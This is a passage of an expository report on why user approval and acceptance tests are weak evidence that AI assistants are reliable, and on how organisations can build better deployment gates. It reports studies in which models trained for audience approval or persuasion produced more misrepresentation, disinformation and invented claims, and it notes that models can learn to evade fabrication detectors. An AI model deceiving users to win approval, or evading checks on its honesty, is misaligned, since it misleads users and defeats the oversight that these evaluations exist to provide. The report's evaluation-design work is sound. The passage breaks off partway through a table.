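El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how training models to win customers, votes or attention affects their honesty. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

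For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two texts. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who explained their thoughts and chose between the two. El and Zou then trained the first model on the text that most of the audience chose. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts. GPT-4o checked new texts for several faults. The table gives results for the second version. Gains are the percentage points above 50% that the trained model scored against the untrained model.

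| Fault | Qwen: gain with audience | Qwen: texts with the fault, before and after | Llama: gain with audience | Llama: texts with the fault, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | +3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | +4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
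| Disinformation in social media posts | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | +7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | +2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news story said at least 78.

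The relative increases sound more alarming than the absolute ones. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 189%, which was about 3 more posts in every 100. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14%, or about 3 more pitches in every 1,000. Llama's increase is smaller than the variation between GPT-4o's three checks of the untrained model, which ranged from 1.8% to 2.5%. The paper's summary pairs the 14% with a 6.3% increase in sales, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The version that raised sales by 6.3% increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

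In another exception, Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training, even though audiences liked them more. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with audience members described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. Populism and misrepresentation still rose, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

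The gains appeared with human readers as well as simulated audiences. El and Zou asked people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, and people chose the trained Llama's text in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). These people had no product to inspect, so they couldn't penalise a false claim the way a real customer might, by returning the watch case.

Misrepresentation can explain little of Llama's gain in sales. It appeared in an extra 0.3% of pitches, which could account for at most about 0.3 of the 5.9 points gained. The rest must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. A company could have discarded every pitch that GPT-4o flagged and kept nearly all the extra sales. But a company that measures only sales has no reason to look for such pitches.

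The experiment is also weaker evidence about competition than its framing suggests. Both texts in each training pair came from the same model, so a monopolist that trained on audience approval would get the same result. Competition mainly gives sellers a reason to train this way, because a seller who keeps the original text may lose customers to one who doesn't.

### A theorem in favour of competition

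In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that competition can serve users well even when every provider has its own agenda. Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system aims to help patients recover but also favours its sponsor's drugs. Because these biases differ, they can cancel out, and the average of the systems' aims may exactly match the doctor's.

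The theorem requires something close to this. Some weighted average of the providers' aims, with no negative weights, must match the user's aims to within an error *ε*. In one version of the model, each provider first commits to a fixed way of conducting conversations. The user then works out how well each would serve her, and deals only with the best. Once no provider can gain by changing its system, the user's result is at least

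*U* − 2*ε*

where *U* is what she would get from a provider that shared her aims perfectly. If *U* is 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 and *ε* is 0.05, she gets at least 0.80.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose *ε* is zero and the user is getting less than *U*. Any provider could then win her by offering the system that is best for her. If none does, every provider must like the present outcome at least as much as the one that is best for her. The present outcome must then also score at least as high on the weighted average of their aims. But that average is the same as the user's own aims, so she must be getting at least *U*, which contradicts the assumption.

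Collina and colleagues found some support for the assumption about averages. They generated 100 AI personas with different prompts and tried to match people's average film ratings. The best weighted combination had 71–75% less error than the best single persona, although a simple average did worse than that persona. In small simulations of the market, the user usually did much better with two providers than with one.

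The argument fails if users can't observe reliability. It assumes that the provider with the best system will win the user, but a user who goes by appearances may not choose that system. In the office with two drafting assistants, the developer of the more reliable one lost despite having the better offer. A provider in that position has no reason to improve accuracy in ways that users won't notice.

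The providers' biases may also point in the same direction. Each drug company favours a different drug, but every company that sells an assistant may want users to come back, and flattery can make them more inclined to. Averaging across providers won't cancel out a bias they all share. The model does not include this motive, because its providers care about what the user finally does and gain nothing from being chosen. Wanting to be chosen would give providers another reason to serve users well if users judged perfectly, but it gives them a reason to look good if users go by appearances.

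Collina and colleagues acknowledge that the user they assume is unrealistically capable, since she uses every system optimally and draws the correct conclusions from its output. They also assume that providers' systems stay fixed and that all users want the same things. A provider that releases a new version every few hours, as Cursor does, could change its system after the user has evaluated it.

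### When reputation works

Economists have studied markets in which buyers can't judge the quality of what they bought even after using it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called qualities of this kind "credence" qualities. For example, a patient whose appendix has been removed feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased, and so can't tell whether the operation was necessary. A user can run a program that an AI assistant wrote to see if it works, but may never learn that the assistant's summary of a document left out an important clause.

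*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment on markets of this kind with 936 participants. Competition between sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but it didn't make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable for providing too little. Liability helped a great deal, but letting sellers build a reputation had little effect. The participants traded imaginary services under simple rules, so the size of these effects may not carry over to AI.

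Reputation can reward reliability better when errors surface soon, users can trace them to the system, and switching is easy. Suppose one assistant makes 100 errors in 1,000 letters and another makes 150. If a fifth of the errors surface before the contract is up for renewal, and staff trace half of those to the assistant, they will blame the first for 10 errors and the second for 15. Staff would then see a difference of 5 errors instead of 50, which a more pleasant tone could easily outweigh. If every error surfaced and staff traced them all, the difference would be hard to miss.

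*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which users discover every error immediately. Ten simulated users repeatedly chose among AI systems to answer factual questions, and adjusted their preferences based only on whether each answer was correct. When Qwen3, the most accurate system, was present from the start, it received 52% of the questions in the first half, compared with the 33% that would have been proportional to its accuracy. When it entered halfway through, it still finished first, with 36%.

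Even with perfect feedback, a system's popularity showed which one was best but was a poor guide to how accurate the others were. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 scored almost the same on the questions, 27.6 and 27.7. Yet in the second half of the run that Qwen3 dominated from the start, DeepSeek won 12% of the questions and Llama under 5%. With so few users, a little early luck can make a lasting difference.

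### What users do when they can switch

Switching between real assistants seems to be easy. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of users that received 388 responses. Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers about which assistants they used, 82.4% used at least two and 52.9% used three or more. Most respondents came from online technology communities, so they probably switch more readily than office staff whose employer chose one product for them.

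People who use several assistants can also find errors by putting the same question to more than one. The survey doesn't show how often they do this. Many may use one assistant for code and another for writing, and so would rarely see two answers disagree. Hallucination was among respondents' most common frustrations, so they did care about errors.

These users gave the leading products, Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, statistically indistinguishable satisfaction ratings. The products may have been equally reliable for them, or the users may have been unable to tell them apart. Habit also seems to affect ratings. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who came to it from a competitor. The people who came from a competitor may also have had different needs, so habit may not explain the whole gap.

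Users may also choose an assistant because it seems to share their views. In an experiment reported in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026), Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. Political identity predicted choices even when participants were paid for accurate answers, and 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before.

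If each company then trains on its own users' feedback, the models may start to give different answers. Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on artificial feedback, 90% of it from one party's supporters and 10% from the other's. On new survey questions that divide the parties, the two models in a pair chose different answers 12–41% of the time, depending on the model family. Most real audiences are less one-sided. Many of these questions also have no right answer, so the result doesn't measure lost accuracy.

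Competition could let some errors persist. Users who share a mistaken belief are unlikely to report an answer that confirms it, and those who would have objected may already have switched to a rival. Companies can reduce this effect by training on feedback from a wider public. In a test with one small model, doing so lowered the rate at which paired models disagreed from 31.9% to 3.8%.

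## Pilots, sign-off and acceptance tests: how much evidence user approval provides

Office staff can't easily switch to a better assistant when their employer has chosen one product for everybody. The employer usually tests the product first, in a pilot or an acceptance test. These tests can show whether a system suits the work and whether it often fails in obvious ways. But ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of checked trials, and failures that users don't notice go unrecorded.

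### What sign-off certifies

Acceptance testing comes from software engineering, where it follows tests for faults inside the program and evaluates the system from the customer's point of view. IEEE's overview *Acceptance Testing* describes it as checking whether the delivered system does its intended job under the conditions it will face in service.

A customer deciding whether to accept a system needs acceptance criteria. ISTQB's *acceptance criteria*, a glossary entry from a body that certifies software testers, defines these as what a system must satisfy before a user, customer or other authorised body accepts it. The customer usually writes them, often with the supplier. In Maryland DoIT's *User Acceptance*, guidance from the US state's information technology department, project staff define the criteria in the concept phase at the start of a project, record them in the project's scope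 document, update them after analysing the requirements, and later test the system against them. Criteria set this early have an advantage over a satisfaction survey because nobody could have chosen them to suit a product that had already made a good impression.

The acceptance criteria for a drafting assistant might be that it opens the case file, picks the right template, fills in the name and deadline, and finishes within a minute. Staff work through a set of test cases, and the customer signs if the assistant passes. The signature certifies that the assistant met the criteria on those cases, but not how often it will fail, unless the criteria include a failure rate.

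Testers may not be looking very hard for failures either. *Acceptance Testing*, an online copy of ISTQB's teaching material, gives "building confidence" as the main objective when users do the testing. Finding defects is often not an objective, and finding many may count as a major risk to the project. This makes sense if the supplier has already removed most defects, since the customer is then checking whether the system is fit for the task. But it also gives the people running the test a reason to hope that users find no defects.

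Acceptance testing suits conventional software better than AI. A payroll program that calculates the tax correctly on one salary will usually do so for other salaries in the same band, and will give the same answer tomorrow. A language model may answer a question correctly and then fail when someone rewords it, so each test case is more like one sample from a very large set of possible inputs. An assistant that fails 7% of the time would pass 40 test cases in a row about one time in 20.

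### How many trials without a failure

The same reasoning shows how long a clean record has to be. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a customer wants 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000. The record must be long enough that a system failing exactly 1 time in 1,000 would have at most a 5% chance of producing it:

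0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The customer therefore needs 2,995 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 4,740.

Less demanding standards need far fewer trials. A customer can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 20 with 59 clean trials, or 1 in 100 with 299. An ordinary pilot can therefore give good evidence against frequent failures, if users would notice them.

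If users notice only a share *d* of failures, they see a failure with probability *pd*, and the customer needs

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *pd*)

The table shows the effect. The two middle detection rates come from Wen and colleagues' timed question-answering experiment, one from before RLHF and one from after. They serve only as illustrations, and the 5% rate is invented.

| Share of failures that users notice | Clean trials needed to show fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 | Failure rate that 2,995 apparently clean trials rule out |
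|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 53.3% | about 5,620 | 1.9 in 1,000 |
| 29.8% | about 10,050 | 3.4 in 1,000 |
| 5% | about 59,900 | 20 in 1,000 |

A customer who doesn't know the detection rate can't tell which row applies. The same clean record is consistent with a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 or one nearly twenty times as high. Extra trials help only if users notice some failures and the customer knows roughly what share they notice.

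In the Copilot pilot at the UK's Department for Business and Trade, users took an average of 72 actions each, or 1.14 per working day. At that rate, one person would need more than ten years to reach 2,995 actions. Across the department's 1,000 licences, however, the total would have been about 72,000, enough for any row of the table.

Nobody counted the failures in the department's pilot. Staff recorded 1,424 uses in their diaries, but the question about false or misleading information covered the whole pilot, so someone who had seen one false statement gave the same answer as someone who had seen thirty. In addition, 22% of respondents skipped the question. The department can't calculate a failure rate from these answers, however many actions they cover. Checking 3,000 uses and recording the outcomes would have given it better evidence of reliability than a satisfaction score from 72,000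 unchecked uses.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble later work and that the system stays the same. Forty staff who all ask for a summary of the same report have tested little more than one task. When the supplier updates the model, the earlier results describe a system no longer in use, and the customer may have to start counting again. Few customers could finish 2,995 trials of a single version of a product like Cursor's, which can change every five hours.

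### The supplier's risk and the customer's risk

An acceptance test that allows no failures can reject a good supplier's system. Suppose the requirement is fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 trials, and a system fails on average once in 2,000. Its failure rate is half the limit, yet it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials and being rejected. Even a system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 26% chance of rejection.

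Manufacturers have long dealt with this problem through acceptance sampling. The customer tests a fixed number of items and accepts the batch if no more than a set number are faulty. The producer's risk is the chance that the customer rejects a good batch, and the consumer's risk is the chance that they accept a bad one. For a given sample size, a stricter limit on faulty items lowers the consumer's risk but raises the producer's. A larger sample can lower both.

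Suppose a customer considers an assistant good if it gets 1% of letters wrong and bad if it gets 5% wrong. The customer tests 200 letters and accepts the assistant if reviewers find no more than four wrong.

| Letters that are wrong | Share of wrong letters that reviewers notice | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 95% |
| 2% | All | 63% |
| 5% | All | 3% |
| 5% | 30% | 82% |

If reviewers notice every error, the plan has a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 3%. If they notice only 30% of the errors, the consumer's risk rises to 82% and the producer's risk falls almost to zero. The paperwork for the test looks the same in both cases.

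The plan, though statistically careful, can also favour the worse system, as the office with two drafting assistants did. An assistant that gets 2% of letters wrong, with every mistake obvious, has a 63% chance of acceptance, while one that gets 5% wrong, with mistakes that are mostly hard to notice, has an 82% chance. To prevent this, the customer needs someone to check the sampled letters against the case files, which is practical for 200 letters even when checking all of them would take too long.

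### Reported and measured speed in programming

During pilots, many organisations ask users whether the system saves time instead of counting its errors, and users can be wrong even about the time saved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this with experienced programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on large open-source projects to which they regularly contributed. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could do with AI tools. The developers had defined each task beforehand, so they could not inflate the results by using AI to produce more code than the task needed.

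The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had. Outside experts had also predicted a speedup. If the decision to keep the tool had been based on these developers' confidence, it would have been kept even though it slowed them down.

The estimated slowdown was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and it applies to tools from the first half of 2025. METR (2026) published a follow-up in February, based on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers who began work in August 2025. Ten developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, with the returning developers' interval running from 38% less time to 9% more.

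METR considers even these results unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from taking part. Participants who ran several AI agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took.

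METR therefore thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. Tools have improved again since then, so the 19% slowdown is not an estimate of AI's current effect on programmers. The study that found it is still good evidence that skilled people can misjudge how a tool affects work they know well.

The follow-up also showed a practical problem for deployment gates. An organisation can measure a system's effect only while some work is still done without it. Once users are confident enough in the system to refuse to work without it, the organisation loses the comparison that could have tested their confidence. A pilot that randomises tasks in its first month will therefore get better data than one that waits until staff depend on the tool.

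Self-reports have become much more favourable. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI had changed the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. A threefold speedup means taking 67% less time, compared with 38% less at the favourable end of METR's estimate for its returning developers. The survey covered different people, later tools and tasks that the experiment excluded, so both results may be right.

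Respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial measured a slowdown over a period that included that month, although value and speed are different things. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, and METR suspects this is because they had the earlier gap between belief and measurement in mind. If so, telling users about past overestimates may make their reports more cautious. Nobody measured the respondents' work, so it is unknown whether this also makes the reports more accurate.

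### Reported and measured benefits in an office

The Department for Business and Trade asked its staff how long each task had taken with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. It sensibly corrected these estimates by counting the time spent as a loss if someone had not used Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available. It also timed people doing set tasks, six with Copilot and five without.

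| Task | Average saving reported | Saving after corrections | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research or reports | 1.6 hours | 0.8 hours | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s |
| Data analysis | 2 hours | 0.6 hours | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s |
| Presentations | 0.8 hours | None | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s |
| Writing an email | 0.2 hours | 0.2 hours | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s |

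The corrections removed 70% of the reported saving on data analysis and all of it on presentations. They were made by asking staff what they had done with the output, without any outside measurement. Any pilot could include those questions, which are probably easier to answer accurately than how much time a tool has saved.

The department concluded that bias in the diaries had only a small effect, because the observed tasks showed similar trends. That conclusion is generous, since the observations supported the diaries on summaries and emails but contradicted them on the other two tasks. Staff had underestimated how quickly Copilot made slides and overestimated its speed on the remaining task. Too few people were observed to show whether the diaries were biased.

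Volunteers could also have biased the diaries. They received about 70% of the licences and returned 82% of the diaries. The department found no significant difference in satisfaction between volunteers and randomly chosen staff, but only about 54 diaries came from the random group. It also collected no data from before the pilot, so it couldn't measure how people's work had changed.

Time savings may also not benefit the organisation. The department found no robust evidence that Copilot had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on the question. Colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement. Some users spent the time they saved on work they considered more valuable, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. Staff may well approve of a tool that gives them time for a walk, since that is a real benefit to them.

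### Why a useful system can still be unreliable

Both METR's trials and the Copilot pilot mainly measured how much a system helps people get work done, not how reliable it is. Errors make a system less useful because they take time to correct, but a system that makes many errors can still be useful if users fix them quickly. A system can also be right nearly every time and still waste time because its answers are slow or hard to find.

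User approval and actual benefit differ most when failures are rare. Suppose an assistant saves half an hour on every letter, but 1 letter in 1,000 contains an error that takes 500 hours of legal work to fix. On average, the assistant saves no time. A pilot of 200 letters has an 82% chance of containing no such error. If it contains none, the staff will truthfully report that they saved 100 hours.

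Users can also save time by checking less. Department for Business and Trade staff reported spending less time on quality assurance than they would have without Copilot in 51% of the cases where they used it to write an email, and in 48% of the cases where they used it to transcribe or summarise a meeting. This may be a real benefit, since good drafts need less checking, but it also means a smaller share of errors is caught, and the diary records the time saved but not the errors missed. Some staff said they might not review an output thoroughly if they weren't going to share it.

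The METR trial is therefore evidence that the developers overstated their speed, but it doesn't show whether they also overrated the correctness of AI-written code. Pilots meant to assess reliability have to measure it separately, as regulators of medical devices and weapons do.

### Medical devices: watching users instead of asking them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews devices that can kill people when users mishandle them. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) is its non-binding guidance for manufacturers. The FDA revised it in August 2026, but according to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, the changes mostly concern definitions and documents and leave the central process intact.

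The process starts with critical tasks, which are those that could seriously harm the patient or the user if done wrongly or not done at all. Manufacturers are to choose these tasks by how severe the harm could be, because the probability of a user's mistake is very hard to estimate in advance. Before the test begins, they decide what counts as success on each task.

For the final test, the manufacturer recruits at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients, who normally can't be its own employees. They receive only the training that real users would get, and some time passes before the test so that they can forget some of it. They then use the finished device in realistic conditions while observers record use errors and close calls. A use error is an action, or a failure to act, that the manufacturer did not expect, that leads to a result the user did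 not expect, and that could cause harm. Results caused solely by a fault in the device don't count. In a close call, someone makes a mistake but recovers in time.

After the test, interviewers ask participants what they thought of the device, whether anything was confusing and how each observed error happened. FDA values these answers because a participant who made no mistakes may still point out a control that could easily mislead someone else. But interviews can't replace observation. The guidance describes a user who makes several errors without noticing and has no complaints afterwards. A satisfaction survey would count that user's response in the device's favour.

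If people make errors on critical tasks during testing, the manufacturer can't just promise to improve the instructions or add training, but must provide further data showing that the change works. A promise to fix the fault in the next version is not acceptable.

Fifteen people are far too few to measure rare errors. If 1 user in 10 makes a certain mistake, there is a 21% chance that none of the 15 will make it, and if 1 in 100 does, the chance is 86%. The method relies instead on finding out why each error happened and removing the cause. An engineer can move a confusing button, but a language model's occasional false statement may have no identifiable cause, so the method works less well for those errors.

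The FDA's approach can also overlook changes that affect trust without altering what users see. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, gives the example of software that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm but doesn't change the interface, the human factors section of its submission needs only a short summary and a statement that the change doesn't affect how people use the device. Yet doctors may search less carefully once the software misses fewer lesions. The example covers only this section, not the evidence that the new algorithm works.

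### Military systems: trust as one measurement among several

The US Department of Defense (DoD) requires testers of AI-enabled systems to assess users' confidence alongside performance. Under its manual on operational tests (DoD, 2024), they must examine how often a system performs its tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, how quickly it responds and how much work it can handle. They also examine whether users have confidence in the system, can predict and interpret what it does, and can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm.

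Recording these separately makes the results easier to act on. If operators distrust an accurate system, they may need better training or a clearer display. If they trust an inaccurate one, more training in how to operate it could make matters worse by encouraging them to use it. A single approval score would be low in the first case and high in the second. The item on unexpected behaviour comes closest to measuring the detection rate, because it concerns what users notice rather than how they feel.

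The US Department of Defense's guidebook on testing during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), lists "calibrated trust" among the areas to test early so that developers can avoid costly rework. By that standard, an increase in trust is not necessarily an improvement.

Under the operational manual, testers also protect the performance figures from developers who might tune the system to the test. They keep an independent dataset that developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. It has to represent real operations, include conditions the system did not meet in training, and allow for erroneous inputs. It should also grow over time. After the system enters service, testers help to monitor it and to maintain the ability to switch back to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem.

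Opinion surveys are often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. Operators can report these better than anyone else because they are facts about the operators themselves. But testers can check whether a target identification was correct by comparing it with the actual target, so they don't need to rely on operators' opinions for that.

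It is unclear how well these rules work in practice, because the manual describes what testers must do but not what they find. The rules may also change, since the same annual report announces an overhaul of test policy and manuals. The manual also excludes generative AI, which includes chatbots and drafting assistants, until procedures for testing it mature.

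## How to design a gate that appearance alone does not pass

Because the Pentagon's rules don't yet cover chatbots or drafting assistants, an organisation that wants to test one has to design its own gate. Some of the available remedies reveal errors that users miss, some prevent training from optimising for the test, and some limit what an organisation can do with a flattering result.

### Checking a random sample

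The simplest remedy is to have someone check a random sample of outputs against the truth, so that the result no longer depends on how many errors users notice. If an office checks 300 of an assistant's letters against the case files and finds 9 wrong, its best estimate of the error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 5.6%.

In a two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI system that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. They evaluated 356 of the 7,545 notes for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The severity scale is worth copying. But the physicians were evaluating a tool they used themselves, and a doctor who misses an error in the clinic may miss it again when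 evaluating the note. A reviewer with the source material, enough time and no part in the original work would provide a stronger check.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies review random samples of the research work their systems produce and report the share with defects and how long each defect took to discover, grouped by severity. The delay shows how long a pilot has to run. If half of all serious defects take more than three weeks to discover, a two-week pilot will miss at least half of them.

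Checking 300 letters at ten minutes each takes 50 hours of skilled work, and a sample of that size reveals little about failures rarer than 1 in 100. The method also works only for statements that can be checked against a correct answer, such as a deadline, which rules out much advice.

### Planting known errors

Random checks measure how often a system is wrong. To judge how far to trust users' approval, an organisation also needs to know how often users notice errors, which it can estimate by planting some.

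Suppose users handle 1,000 ordinary tasks mixed with 100 that contain known errors, without being told which are which. They catch 40 of the 100 planted errors, so their detection rate is 40%. They also report 12 errors in the ordinary tasks. If they notice natural errors at the same rate, those 12 are 40% of the total:

estimated errors = 12 ÷ (40/100) = 30

The estimated error rate is therefore 3%, compared with the 1.2% that users reported. The estimate is imprecise because both counts are small. Allowing for chance in each gives a rough 95% range of 16 to 55 errors, or 1.6% to 5.5%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 12 reported errors, so planting more errors would narrow the range only a little.

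Someone must confirm each of the 12 reports, because users also flag correct work. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured this in *EduPanel* with 12 people with teaching experience who rated educational videos. An AI system suggested scores on a five-point scale, and the researchers changed some of them by at least two points. The raters knew that the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. They disagreed with 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the correct ones. At that false-alarm rate, users in the example would wrongly flag about 97 of the 970 correct tasks, and an organisation that counted every flag would greatly overestimate the number of errors.

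Software testers have used the method for decades. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to calculate confidence limits for an earlier version by the computer scientist Harlan Mills. The name "capture-recapture" comes from ecology, where biologists mark some animals, release them and count how many of the next catch are marked. In a teaching example from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, someone plants 100 faults in a program. Testers find 73 of them and 219 real faults, so the program probably had 300 real faults and still has 81. The page also repeats a warning that planted faults can get left in the software. For an AI assistant, that would mean sending a customer a letter with a deliberate error in it.

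Airport security avoids this danger. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and records whether officers spot them. The weapons aren't actually in the bags, so missing one puts nobody at risk. According to TSA's *Covert Testing*, the agency has tens of thousands of these images, which can appear in any bag at any time, and it regularly adds new kinds of threat.

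The record-keeping worked less well than the images. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that some airports had not submitted their results in each of the six years examined, partly because of incompatible software. TSA had not done a national analysis of the results it did have. An organisation that plants errors needs to decide beforehand who will collect the results and what they will do with them.

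### Why selection makes the estimate too low

The calculation assumes that planted and natural errors are equally visible. Selecting systems by approval tends to make this assumption false, because it removes the natural errors that people can see and leaves the planted ones unchanged.

Suppose an assistant makes 30 obvious errors and 30 subtle ones in 1,000 tasks. Users notice 70% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they report 21 + 3 = 24. To estimate the total, the organisation plants equal numbers of obvious and subtle errors, finds that users catch 40% of them, and correctly estimates 24 / 0.4 = 60 errors. The developer then trains the assistant on users' approval, which eliminates 20 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. Users now report 7 + 3 = 10 errors. They still catch 40% of the planted errors, so the organisation estimates 10 / 0.4 = 25 errors, although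 the assistant makes 40.

The organisation can correct this by estimating each kind of error separately. Dividing 7 by 0.7 and 3 by 0.1 gives the correct totals of 10 obvious errors and 30 subtle ones. This works only if the planted errors include every kind the system makes, so the best ones to plant are copies of the system's own errors, especially those that users missed and a random check later found. The organisation must also replace the planted errors as the system changes, because training can make errors harder to notice, as it did in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment.

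Planted faults can also be harder to detect than real ones. The software researcher Andrews found that this seemed true of faults planted by hand, while faults made by mechanical changes to the code resembled real ones. In *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, researchers used 17 independently written programs to make 408 versions with one planted error each. Planted and natural errors were about equally hard to find overall, but individual errors varied widely in difficulty, and a planted error occasionally corrected a natural one.

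Whoever chooses the planted errors has a lot of control over how many get caught. In a study by Dong and colleagues, raters caught 29% of planted scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. A vendor could therefore make its users look more vigilant by planting bigger errors.

Planting good errors also takes work. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their 34 because the raters could not fairly have been expected to identify them. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in research papers to test AI reviewers. The reviewers caught the first set too easily for the results to be informative. Making harder errors required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The errors planted for a drafting assistant should also include both missing and false facts.

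A textbook chapter, *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), calls the method's assumptions "troubling" and warns against putting much confidence in its estimates, but says they are better than guesses. That seems right for deployment gates too. Selection tends to make planted errors easier to notice than natural ones. When it does, the estimate is a minimum for the number of natural errors, and a system should not pass if even that minimum is too high.

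### Keeping the test out of training

A gate loses much of its value if developers train the system on the same signal that the gate measures, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o. Developers can fix this by keeping at least one of the gate's measures out of training.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and persuade a simulated juror to convict. The models were supposed to use only the evidence provided, but the main reward was how far the juror's belief moved. With a sceptical juror, one model's average gain in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the number of invented claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. A gate that counted invented claims would have stopped this model, even though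 the juror's belief showed a large improvement.

These results concern persuasion, with an AI juror and an AI judge of fabrication, so they support the remedy only indirectly. They also show a limit to keeping every measure out of training. The best balance of persuasion and honesty came from combining guidance on acceptable strategies with penalties for bad ones, and a developer can't penalise fabrication without measuring it. As with the penalty for agreement discussed earlier, the model can then learn to evade the detector. A developer can use one detector in training and keep another, preferably a human audit, for the gate.

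A thumbs-down often identifies a real fault, so it is better to train on user approval and judge the result by another measure than to exclude approval from training. The gate still fails if the two measures share a weakness, as ratings and return visits do, since a system can improve both by looking reliable. It also becomes less effective over time if developers see detailed results and adjust the system until it passes. The customer can prevent this by telling developers only the kinds of error found and testing on new cases each time.

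### Asking again after the outcome

Users can judge some advice much better once they know the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to training. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, predicts what would happen after a user acted on a chatbot's advice and shows the evaluator that outcome before asking for a rating. The chatbot gains nothing by making the user too optimistic, because the prediction doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user.

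They tested two versions of a shopping assistant with 200 people. Each participant needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant which products had it. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether their product had the feature, and everyone rated the assistant again. Buyers could also return the product.

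| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
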